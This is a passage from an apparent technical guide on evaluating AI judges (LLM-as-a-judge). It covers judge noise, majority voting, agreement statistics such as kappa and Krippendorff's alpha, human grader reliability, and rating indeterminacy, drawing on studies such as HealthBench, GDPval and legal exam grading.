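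On real leaderboards, the choice of questions still seems to cause more uncertainty than the judge's noise. When Ayyagari repeated the simulations without the judge's noise, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Gemini's Arena-Hard leaderboard remained unresolved, the same number as with it. With the questions fixed and only the judge's noise left, three pairs were unresolved. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding the judge's noise to the question sampling left at most one more pair unresolved.

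Smyth and colleagues also found that their averages were stable. They had reported that 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. When they repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts at random for each review, the average was 81.1%. The interval from this resampling, 80.5% to 81.7%, covers only the judge's randomness and doesn't account for the choice of review tasks, of which there were only five.

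Neither term in the formula covers the choice of judge. Dalerci and colleagues compared GPT-4o Mini's variation over ten runs with the variation between it and two other judges on the same outputs. Depending on what the judges assessed, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 across GPT-4o Mini's runs and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges. The paper describes the variance between judges as 2–4 times larger, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations. The variances differ by a factor of roughly 5 to 17. Running GPT-4o Mini ten more times would give a more precise estimate of its own average score, but wouldn't show how much other judges' scores differ from it.

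### Asking the same judge again

When each verdict matters individually, repeated runs are more useful, because the tester can take a majority vote. If one run gives the judge's usual verdict with probability $p$, and there are two possible verdicts, the majority of three independent runs gives it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

This is 95% at $p = 0.86$ but only 57% at $p = 0.55$. Voting therefore works well on comparisons where the judge was already fairly consistent, but helps very little where its verdicts are nearly random. At $p = 0.55$, even 11 runs reach only 63%, and 101 runs reach about 84%.

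The formula is also too optimistic when a judge is steadier on some items than on others. Suppose a judge never changes its verdict on half the items and gives its usual verdict 72% of the time on the rest. A single run matches the usual verdict 86% of the time on average, but a three-run majority matches it 90% of the time, not the 95% the formula gives. This probably explains why Yagubyan needed 11 runs to reach 95% with a similar single-run figure.

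A tester can get the same three-run majority with fewer runs on average by calling the judge twice and adding a third run only if the first two disagree, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At $p = 0.86$ the first two disagree 24% of the time, so the average is 2.24 runs instead of three. The tester should make sure that the provider isn't returning stored verdicts, which would look like agreement.

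A majority vote favors the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge is correct on some item in only 40% of runs, a three-run majority is correct 35% of the time. Voting helps overall only if the judge is right more often than not on most of the items where its verdict varies. That was the case in *Rating Roulette*, where Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the judges' verdicts on summaries with human labels. The figures for this comparison are balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

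| Judge | One run, average and standard deviation | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% ± 2.06 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% ± 0.50 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% ± 0.32 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The vote added between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak because none of the three drops is larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. The table does support the claim that a repeatable verdict is no more accurate than a randomly sampled one. Taking the most probable word at every step doesn't necessarily lead to the verdict the judge would reach most often, and voting can't help because every run gives the same verdict.

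### Reading the probabilities instead

A tester with access to the judge's probabilities can average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability, instead of drawing one. Girrbach and colleagues used this method to separate tied answers, and it also removes the randomness of drawing the final score. For the judge that puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 7, the weighted score is 7.6. Repeated sampling would approach the same number slowly. Single scores from this judge have a standard deviation of about 0.49, so it would take 24 runs to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.1.

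The weighted score is also less sensitive to the small arithmetic differences that remain at temperature zero. If 7 and 8 are almost equally likely, a tiny change in their probabilities can switch the written score from one to the other, but it moves the weighted score only from, say, 7.499 to 7.501. In a comparison, the tester can likewise read the probabilities of "A" and "B" and treat 51% against 49% as close to a tie rather than a win.

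Weighting scores by their probabilities removes only part of the noise if the judge writes out its reasoning first. The score probabilities depend on that reasoning, and another run with different reasoning may end with an 80% probability on a score of 7. Averaging the weighted scores from several runs addresses the variation in both the reasoning and the final score. A judge that gives its score immediately avoids the problem, but it may grade worse without the reasoning.

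Some providers don't reveal the probabilities. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe how other researchers worked around this with GPT-4 in 2023. Those researchers set the temperature to 1, sampled 20 scores and estimated the probabilities from their frequencies. For the judge in the example, sampling 20 scores gives a standard error of about 0.11.

An average can also hide a split in the judge's scores. If a judge puts 50% probability on a score of 3 and 50% on a score of 9, the weighted score is 6, which the judge would never give. The rubric may be ambiguous about whether a missing warning is a fatal flaw or a minor one. Recording the spread along with the average would reveal the split. The remedy is to clarify the rubric, since averaging can't determine which reading the tester meant.

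### Where the noise does damage

Noise in a grader's verdicts largely averages out over 500 questions, but it still affects each verdict. A developer who wants to know which model is better can mostly ignore it. It matters more to a student whose exam an AI model marks only once, since a second marking might give a different score, and to a parent who receives whichever reply a judge happened to prefer.

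Picking the highest-scoring answer also favours answers that the judge scored too high by chance. Suppose a system writes ten equally good drafts and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about the same as in Yagubyan's repeated scores. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 0.9 points above what the drafts deserve. The user is no worse off, since the drafts are equally good, but a developer who reports that score will overstate the system's quality.

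For leaderboards of the size Ayyagari studied, a gap of less than three percentage points on Arena-Hard or 0.2 points on MT-Bench doesn't support a claim that one model is better. Most of that uncertainty comes from the limited number of questions, so besides running the judge at least five times, as Ayyagari advises, evaluators need an error margin that includes the uncertainty from the questions.

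When grading uses a pass mark, a small difference in score can decide whether an answer passes. With the same standard deviation of 0.6 and a pass mark of 7, an answer whose scores average 8.5 fails less than 1% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. An answer that averages 7.1 should also pass, but it fails about 43% of the time. Regrading only the answers near the pass mark can reduce these errors without regrading everything, as long as it covers both sides of the mark and uses the average of the runs. If a tester instead regrades each failure once and accepts any pass, the failure rate for the answer averaging 7.1 drops to about 19%, but answers that should fail also get a second chance to pass.

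## Human graders and how agreement with them is measured

Testers without an answer key usually check a judge against human scores. People will read the answers, such as medical advice or essays, so their opinions matter in themselves, and often there is nothing else to compare the judge with. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) go further in *AltRA-Test*, saying that human judgment defines the correct label for tasks such as rating the quality of a response.

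Human scores can be both biased and noisy. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research on breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline cases with atypia (abnormal-looking cells). When pathologists reread the same atypia slides, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Errors in human scores make even a perfect judge look imperfect. Suppose two human graders each reach the right pass-or-fail verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A judge that is always right will agree with either of them 90% of the time, while the two humans will agree with each other only 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). So an 85% agreement rate between a judge and a human is hard to interpret without knowing how often two humans agree.

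### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If a careful grader passes 90% of answers, someone who passes every answer without reading it will agree with that grader 90% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

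$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader handed out verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it can be negative.

Suppose two graders sort 200 answers into "good" and "bad" and agree on 85% of them. If both say "good" 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the answers. If both say "good" half the time, chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 50\%$.

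| | Both say "good" 80% of the time | Both say "good" 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "good" | 145 answers | 85 answers |
| Both say "bad" | 25 answers | 85 answers |
| They disagree | 30 answers | 30 answers |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.17 / 0.32 = 0.53 | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 |

The first kappa is lower because the graders agreed less often on which answers were bad. In the first column, each grader called 40 answers bad, and the other agreed on only 25 of them. In the second column, each called 100 answers bad, and the other agreed on 85. The second pair is much more dependable for catching bad answers, although the percent agreement is the same.

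In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, six human graders and a judge agreed 86.7% of the time. Their kappa was 0.71, which implies that they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance. Researchers often describe a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial", a label that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 without evidence for the cut-offs.

When nearly all answers are good, two careful graders can get a low kappa because there are so few bad answers to agree on that a handful of disagreements lowers it sharply. Kappa is therefore best reported with percent agreement and how often each grader used each verdict.

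### Krippendorff's alpha and correlation

Kappa in its basic form handles two graders and treats every disagreement as equally serious, so a 7 against an 8 counts the same as a 2 against a 9. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of graders, tolerates missing scores and can take the size of a disagreement into account:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores, whichever answers they belong to. The disagreement between two numerical scores is usually the square of their difference.

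Suppose one grader gives four answers 6, 8, 3 and 9, and another gives them 7, 8, 4 and 8. Their scores never differ by more than a point. $D_o$ is 0.75, $D_e$ is 9.11, and alpha is 0.92. On four other answers, the first grader gives 8, 8, 9 and 8, and the second gives 9, 8, 8 and 9. The differences are just as small, so $D_o$ is still 0.75, but $D_e$ is only 0.54 and alpha is −0.40. Like the intraclass correlation in Lin's study, alpha can be low simply because nearly all the answers got similar scores.

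In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three human graders scored legal reasoning from 1 to 5. Their scores were within a point of each other 87–91% of the time, but their alpha for comprehensiveness was 0.09. Despite the high rate of near agreement, the scores contained almost no shared information about which analyses were more comprehensive.

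*Correlation* measures how closely one grader's scores rise and fall with another's. For scores $x_i$ and $y_i$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the usual version, Pearson's $r$, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Correlation ignores any constant difference in strictness because it subtracts each grader's average from their scores. If one grader gives five answers 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and a harsher one gives them 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, their correlation is a perfect 1. Yet they never give the same answer the same score, and with a pass mark of 6 the first passes four answers and the second passes two. Alpha counts the constant difference and is 0.40 for these scores.

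Similar average marks can occur alongside large disagreements on individual essays. In a study in *Assessment & Evaluation in Higher Education*, reported by Times Higher Education, William Kay of Cardiff University and his co-authors had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays. The overall marks were fairly close to the human ones on average, but ChatGPT tended to mark weak essays too high and strong ones too low. For one essay, the ChatGPT and human marks differed by 40 points out of 100.

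### How judges compare with human graders

Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the yes-or-no verdicts that OpenAI collected from physicians to check HealthBench's judge. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 77.0% of their verdicts were "met".

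With those proportions, percent agreement barely distinguishes a physician from a grader that always answers "met". Two physicians agreed about 77.5% of the time, and the constant grader would agree with a physician 77.0% of the time. Chance agreement between two physicians is $0.77^2 + 0.23^2$, or about 65%, so their kappa is roughly 0.36. The constant grader's kappa is zero.

HealthBench instead reports *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "not met" is high only if the grader finds most of the unmet criteria and seldom gives that verdict wrongly. A grader that always chose "met" would get a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the judge, got 0.709, and physicians compared with one another got between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The physicians did not agree very closely with one another, and the judge agreed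 with them about as closely as they did.

The judge fell somewhat short in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. Experts compared unlabelled pieces of work, usually an AI model's and a human professional's. A verdict $H$ is 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is the average of

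$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a win against a tie counts as half an agreement. On this measure, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated judge agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

A coin toss would score 50%, whatever the experts said. The experts score 20.8 points above that and the judge scores 15.7 points above it, about three quarters of the experts' margin. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the judge as only 5% below the human level, but they don't consider it a full substitute for experts. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's, so the average depends on which models the testers included.

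A 2026 study in Rwanda tested judges on 524 pairs of queries and responses, and the best judge matched local clinicians on only 4 of the 11 criteria. An average over all the criteria would hide this. A hospital could reasonably let the judge grade those four and have doctors continue to grade the other seven.

The companion study *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (Rutunda and Williams, 2026) compared answers from five AI models with answers from Rwandan clinicians. Six senior doctors graded the answers for about $9 per pair. They graded some answers in English and others in Kinyarwanda, and some of the text they read was machine-translated, which the researchers had to account for in the analysis.

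The last comparison measures something different from agreement. In a 2026 study also titled *Judging the Judges*, but unrelated to the 2024 one about reference answers, Peng He, Zhaohui Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 12 school science units. Each model scored nine aspects of every unit from 0 to 3 and gave its reasons. Two science education experts then accepted or rejected each score and each reason. (The paper counts 648 outputs, but 12 units, nine aspects and three models make 324. The two experts' reviews double that.)

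The experts accepted 69.6% of the scores and 86.1% of the reasons. Claude was much stricter than the others, with an average score of 2.18. The experts accepted only 37.0% of its scores but 81.6% of its reasons. A grader can correctly notice that students never had to explain why their design worked and still deduct too much for that omission. Sensible explanations from a judge are therefore little evidence that its scores are right.

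The acceptance rates probably overstate how well the models grade, because the experts saw each score before deciding whether they agreed, and accepting a 3 is easier than arriving at it independently. The researchers had also chosen units known to be good. The experts accepted 87.1% of Gemini's scores, but its average of 2.955 means that at least 103 of the 108 were 3s, the maximum, so a program that always gave a 3 might have done about as well.

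| Study | Measure | Between humans | Judge and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas, on HealthBench | Macro F1 | 0.57–0.73, by theme | 0.709 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, GDPval | Agreement, with half credit when only one grader declares a tie | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *Judging the Judges*, school science | Kappa between humans, acceptance rate for judges | 0.29–0.49, by subject | 69.6% |

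The rows use different measures, so they can't be compared to rank the judges. Even within medicine, results vary with the task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians and a kappa of 0.852 for a judge that sorted AI replies to surgical patients' questions into four categories. The judge and the physicians used the same structured definitions, which probably increased their agreement.

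### What affects human graders

Expertise and attention both seem to matter, but they are hard to separate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 AI models, 165 crowd workers and three PhD students, the researchers themselves. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less than recent models did. They had less training than the students and less reason to read carefully, and either or both could explain the lower agreement.

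More specialised knowledge may do little to increase agreement among qualified graders. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less often when grading within their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could have missed a real effect. A few harsh physicians were not responsible for the disagreement either. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

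Careful grading can take more time than testers have. Each comparison in GDPval took an expert over an hour. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, testing a single AI model takes about 2,000 hours of expert work. Paying graders per item gives them a reason to hurry. The Rwandan researchers paid their doctors this way, but nothing suggests that those doctors hurried. A grader who had only five minutes for a GDPval task could check the layout and the summary, but probably not the calculations in a spreadsheet.

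Fatigue is harder to assess, because none of these studies measured it. The HealthBench data can't show it, since no physician graded the same case twice. The pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings 53% of the time, and tiredness may explain some of the disagreement, but so may forgetting, changed standards and borderline cases. Testers can check for fatigue with little extra work by having graders rescore a few answers late in the day and comparing the scores. They should also shuffle the answers, so that one system's answers aren't all graded when the graders are tired.

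Good presentation can sway people as well as judges. Rutunda and Williams report that the doctors in their study appeared to favour the AI models' structured, comprehensive answers over the clinicians' shorter ones. This is the researchers' interpretation, and a fuller answer may actually be better. Still, human graders might rate Reply B, the page-long answer to the parent of the feverish child, above Reply A partly because it has a table.

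In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 extra instructions to check its files for mistakes, inspect the layout and avoid wordiness, and its win rate with human experts rose by five percentage points. Better formatting probably accounts for some of this, but the instructions also asked for correct content. A neat slide deck is part of the job for many of these tasks, so graders who prefer one aren't necessarily making a mistake.

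A statement that a judge "agrees with humans" is hard to interpret without knowing who those humans were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state whether they validated an automated grader against human graders, how many human graders there were, what qualifications they had and how well the automated grader agreed with them.

### Is it enough to agree as often as another human?

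Researchers often conclude that a judge is good enough once it agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that their judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the same comparison on three measures. The judges' kappa with the human labels was between 0.77 and 0.84, and on each measure it was within the range for pairs of human experts. The researchers take this as support for using the judges on the whole benchmark.

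The comparison establishes that replacing one human with the judge wouldn't make a panel of graders much less consistent. Omar and colleagues turned it into a formal test, building on *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) but without needing the same people to grade every item:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and pick three human scores for each.
2. Calculate the agreement among the three humans, using Krippendorff's alpha.
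3. Replace one of the three scores on each item with the judge's and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this many times. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of the samples, it increases disagreement by less than 10%.

With standard instructions, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. When Omar and colleagues chose the best instructions for each judge, the number rose to 95, so even on this test, replacing a human was justified in fewer than half of the combinations.

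Passing the test means little when the humans barely agree. The legal study's alpha of 0.09 corresponds to a disagreement of 0.91, and the permitted loss is 10% of that, or 0.091. The judge could remove all the agreement in the panel and still stay within the permitted loss, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

Nakamura and colleagues offer the best evidence for the claim. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and both kinds of disagreement tended to fall on the same texts. If a judge made mistakes that people don't, more of its disagreements would probably fall on texts that people found easy. Clearer instructions increased agreement among the students and between the students and the models. However, the tasks were yes-or-no classifications of political texts, and the researchers drafted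 the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, which may have made them easier for AI models to follow.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge did disagree with people on easy items. The paper examined how AI models respond when a user disputes their claims. The judge sorted the outcomes into four categories. Its kappa with a human expert was 0.52, nearly the same as the 0.54 between two experts. But on the items where both experts chose the same category, the judge agreed with them only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers merged the categories into two, according to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, agreement rose to 85.2%. The judge could evidently tell whether the model had backed down, but often missed finer distinctions that the experts agreed on.

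The two kappas aren't perfectly comparable, because the judge's comes from 320 responses and the second expert's from 100. The result is still a good reason to examine the unanimous items separately. When two humans disagree, a judge that matches one must differ from the other, so a differing verdict is more likely to be the judge's error when the humans agree.

Agreement among several judges can't replace this check. In the legal study, the judges' alpha for comprehensiveness was 0.41, much higher than the humans' 0.09, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16–0.33). These correlations were weak partly because the human average was itself noisy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine graders agreed almost perfectly on 300 responses, with an average correlation of 0.967, so human noise would explain little of any weak correlation between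 judges and humans there.

None of these checks can detect an error shared by the humans and the judge. Suppose 15 of 100 answers contain a falsehood so well written that every human grader and the judge accept it. If any two graders, human or AI, agree on 80% of the other 85 answers, or 68, they agree on 83 of the 100 overall. The judge then agrees with humans as often as they agree with each other, even though it is wrong about all 15 answers that contain a falsehood.

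A flawless judge would score lower on the same comparison, because it would reject the 15 false answers that every human accepted. If the humans' mistakes on the other 85 answers are independent, it would agree with each human on about 75 of them, giving 75% agreement instead of 83%. A tester who chose the judge with the higher agreement would therefore choose the one that shares the humans' mistakes.

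Human graders and judges are likely to make the same errors when they are missing the same information. A person shown only the reply that the cost of a second floor "could not be determined" would probably accept it, just as the judge did before it saw the passages with the price. Adding more human graders wouldn't help, since they would lack the passages too. Testers can instead give fewer graders the sources and enough time to check them. They can also plant errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in Reply B's table of doses, and count how many the human graders and the judge each catch.

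## When more than one score is defensible

When an error has been planted in an answer, only one verdict on it is correct, so a grader who misses it has made a mistake. Graders can also disagree because a criterion is vague or because several scores are defensible. An agreement rate counts all these disagreements the same way, although they need different remedies.

### Mistakes, vague criteria and defensible differences

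Suppose two doctors grade Reply B, the page-long answer to the parent of the feverish child. One misses the table of doses and says the reply gives none, which pointing to the table should settle. They also disagree about whether the reply is "concise", because one is thinking of a medical leaflet and the other of a phone screen. A word limit would settle that. Finally, they disagree about whether the reply should tell the parent to phone a nurse line at ten at night. Both have read the sentence and understood the question, but one worries more about a missed infection and the other about an exhausted family.

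A tester can often find out why graders disagree by first showing them what they overlooked and then defining any unclear term. If they still disagree, both scores may well be defensible, though one of the graders may just be stubborn.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two ways a task can be unclear. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to tell what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Both can cause *rating indeterminacy*, and so can a difference of principle like the one between the two critics of the poem.

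### One answer, or every acceptable answer

Some information about indeterminacy is lost before anyone calculates an agreement rate. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) attribute this loss to *forced choice*, in which a grader must select one option even if several seem right. They recommend collecting *response sets*, in which the grader selects every option they consider reasonable.

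Suppose a third reply tells the parent, "Try not to panic, lots of mums and dads get worked up about this!" Ten human graders are asked whether it is patronising. Three accept only "yes", two accept only "no", and five think either answer is reasonable. If the tester makes those five choose one answer, three might say "yes" and two "no".

| What the graders accept | Number of graders | Forced to choose "yes" | Forced to choose "no" |
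|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only "no" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Either | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Under forced choice, a judge that answers "yes" contradicts four graders, and a judge that answers "no" contradicts six. With response sets, which let graders select both answers, the "yes" judge contradicts only the two graders who reject "yes", and the "no" judge contradicts three. The "no" judge therefore looks clearly worse under forced choice but only slightly worse with response sets.

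The six-to-four split could also come from a group in which six people accept only "yes" and four accept only "no", or from one in which all ten accept both. Forced choices can't distinguish these groups, no matter how many you collect.

The tester then has to combine the ten ratings into a label. Guerdan and colleagues compare four ways of doing this, two for each kind of rating:

| Kind of label | What it records | Label for the third reply |
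|---|---|---|
| Hard | The most common forced choice | "Yes" |
| Soft | The share of graders choosing each option | "Yes" 0.6, "no" 0.4 |
| Hard response set | Which options count as acceptable | "Yes" and "no" |
| Soft response set | The share of graders accepting each option | "Yes" 0.8, "no" 0.7 |

The shares in the last row add up to 1.5 because the five flexible graders count towards both options.

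The measure of agreement has to suit the label. With a hard label, a tester can count how often the judge matches it. With a soft response set, Guerdan and colleagues run the judge repeatedly, ask it for every acceptable option each time, and calculate the squared distance between its shares and the human ones:

$$d = (y_J - y_H)^2 + (n_J - n_H)^2$$

where $y$ and $n$ are the shares accepting "yes" and "no", for the judge ($J$) and the humans ($H$). They average this distance over all the items. A judge that accepts only "yes" in every run has a distance of $0.2^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.53$ on the third reply. One that always accepts "yes" and also accepts "no" in six runs out of ten has a distance of only 0.05. If both say "yes" when forced to choose, the hard label gives them the same perfect result.

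The kind of label can also change what happens to a reply. Suppose a company blocks a reply when at least 70% of graders would accept calling it patronising. The third reply passes if the company uses forced choices (60%), but is blocked if it uses response sets (80%). Guerdan and colleagues treat this threshold as a policy decision. The wording of the question is also a policy decision, because 70% of the graders would accept calling the same reply "not patronising". A company that used the same threshold to approve replies as "not patronising" would approve this one.

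### How much worse the chosen judge can be

Teams often use human ratings to choose a judge, then use that judge to filter replies or estimate how many have some fault. Guerdan and colleagues compared the judges selected by the usual validation methods with those selected by their own method. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judges selected by the usual methods performed up to 31% worse, though on some tasks the choice of method made no difference. In the first version of the study, they tested five commercial models on rating the toxicity of online comments, and the gap was as large as 34%.

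The tasks covered qualities such as relevance, fluency, coherence, factual consistency and toxicity. In one case, a measure based on forced choices favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge of whether summaries were fluent, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. These models are old, but stronger ones can have the same problem, because judges differ in which option they pick when they consider several acceptable. Two judges with the same view of a reply can therefore give different forced choices.

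The evidence has a large gap, however. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what the human graders would have accepted. They used a number, $\beta$, for the probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. In the patronising example, two of the four graders who said "no" would also have accepted "yes", so $\beta$ is 0.5. The share accepting "yes" is then

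$$0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$$

The researchers could estimate $\beta$ for the judges by asking them both kinds of question. For fluency, it ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. They then tried values from the judges' range as the human $\beta$. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until the human $\beta$ reached roughly 0.2 to 0.3. If people seldom accept a second answer, testers lose little by making them choose just one.

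The comparison also favours response sets because the researchers used them to define the correct decision about each item. Someone who thinks a company should follow people's first choices wouldn't regard all of the 31% as a loss. Response sets are the better target for measuring what people would find acceptable, but the experiment can't show whether that is the right thing to measure.

Testing the assumption on a particular task takes fairly few ratings. With about 100 ratings in both formats, the researchers could estimate $\beta$ and choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets, so a team with thousands of old forced-choice ratings doesn't need to collect them all again.

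### Keeping the distribution

One way to handle indeterminacy is to keep the distribution of ratings as the label instead of reducing it to a single verdict. This suits a developer who wants to know how a chatbot's users will react. If 80% of them would accept "patronising" as a description of a reply, the developer should know that, even if 70% would also accept "not patronising".

A distribution describes a particular group of people, such as Guerdan and colleagues' examples of the users in a region, women over 45 and licensed radiologists. Ten students may take the third reply differently than worried parents would. Ten people are also too few for a precise estimate. If the true share accepting "yes" is 80%, a random sample of ten has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

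AI judges may not reproduce the range of defensible scores. *SoK* (Nagl, October 2026), a review of research on grading law exams and other legal writing, describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners interpreted the grading regulation differently on points it didn't cover. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's interpretation, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. The study had only 15 answers, but it suggests that replacing the examiners with a panel of AI judges could lose the minority view, and that averaging over more judges wouldn't restore it.

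A distribution of scores is also less useful when somebody needs one decision. If six examiners would pass a student and four would fail them, the student still needs a single result.

### Tightening the rubric

If graders disagree because a criterion is vague, the tester can define it more precisely, for example by replacing "is patronising" with "tells the parent how to feel". Graders would probably agree more, but a reply could still talk down to the parent without telling them how to feel. The guide to the study's software, posted by lguerdan, says that added context and better definitions reduce indeterminacy but often can't remove it for subjective qualities such as helpfulness.

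Another way to tighten the task is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. The ten graders would then return three "yes", two "no" and five "maybe", which preserves all the information in their response sets. Without the instruction, some would use "maybe" when they were undecided.

A rubric can reduce disagreement between graders of law exams. Nagl reviews a study of a German mock exam in which the spread between human graders was 5.25 points on an 18-point scale without a grading scheme and 2.94 with one. Different people graded with and without the scheme, so some of the difference may be due to the graders. In the Thai study, too, the examiners agreed much more closely where the regulation was explicit.

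Graders can also disagree when a rubric allows for only one of several good solutions. Suppose a case asks whether a buyer can claim damages. Question A, worth 4 points, is whether there was a contract. Question B, worth 6, is whether the seller broke it. A student argues well that there was no contract, and the examiner considers this defensible. Question B then doesn't arise. If the total stays at 10, the student can get at most 40% for a sound answer. If the examiner removes question B from the total, the student can get 100% for much less work than other students did. Nagl concludes that the examiner needs a rule for making the alternative paths comparable.

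The student might instead be wrong that there was no contract, and some later steps may then be wrong only because of that first mistake. German examination law forbids penalising the same error again in those steps, so the grader has to judge them against the student's own earlier conclusion. New mistakes still count separately. The grader can't tell these cases apart with a rubric that records only "question B missing".

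Nagl therefore favours criteria that reward the argument instead of the result. The student would earn points for stating the legal requirement, applying it to the facts and weighing the objections, whichever way they decide. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether AI judges can grade this way, and Nagl found no study that deliberately gave a judge defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, gives reason for concern. Its judge compares answers with a reference solution, and it disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different line of reasoning.

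### Giving someone the authority to decide

A hospital that has to publish one policy about late-night calls can appoint a senior doctor to choose it. The graders then check whether a reply follows it, and they can usually agree about that even if some of them would have chosen a different one. The score measures compliance with the policy and doesn't show that the doctors who preferred another were wrong.

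Examination law works in a similar way. It requires a grader to apply a stated standard and justify the result, and Nagl adopts this definition for automatic graders. AI researchers usually treat an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade and validate it by how well the two agree. But a grader that rewarded length could predict an examiner's marks almost perfectly if the better students also wrote more, and it would still fail the legal test because length is not part of the standard.

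In Germany, each examiner sets their own standard for a task and must apply it equally to every script. The law doesn't require examiners to share a standard, so two of them could give the same script 9 and 12 points out of 18 without either acting improperly. But if one examiner gave 9 and 12 to two scripts that met the standard equally well, the difference would be an error.

Courts fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong, but they give the examiner more discretion in judging how persuasive or well organised the answer is. A weakly argued answer can therefore earn fewer points than a strong one with the same conclusion, as long as the examiner doesn't treat the conclusion as wrong. The examiner must give the student the main reasons for the grade, but not a reason for every point. If the student raises a substantiated objection, the examiner must personally reconsider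 the grade.

A company comparing two chatbots doesn't need all of these rules, which come from exams that control entry to a profession. But it is still useful to grade the conclusion separately from the quality of the argument. Graders of the fever replies could accept both "call tonight" and "call in the morning" and still deduct points from a reply that gave no reason for its advice.

An authority also has to say which errors are serious enough to fail an otherwise good answer, and examiners disagree. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a judge had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet gave three AI-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether a written rule about such errors would have helped.

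### Does tolerance excuse careless grading?

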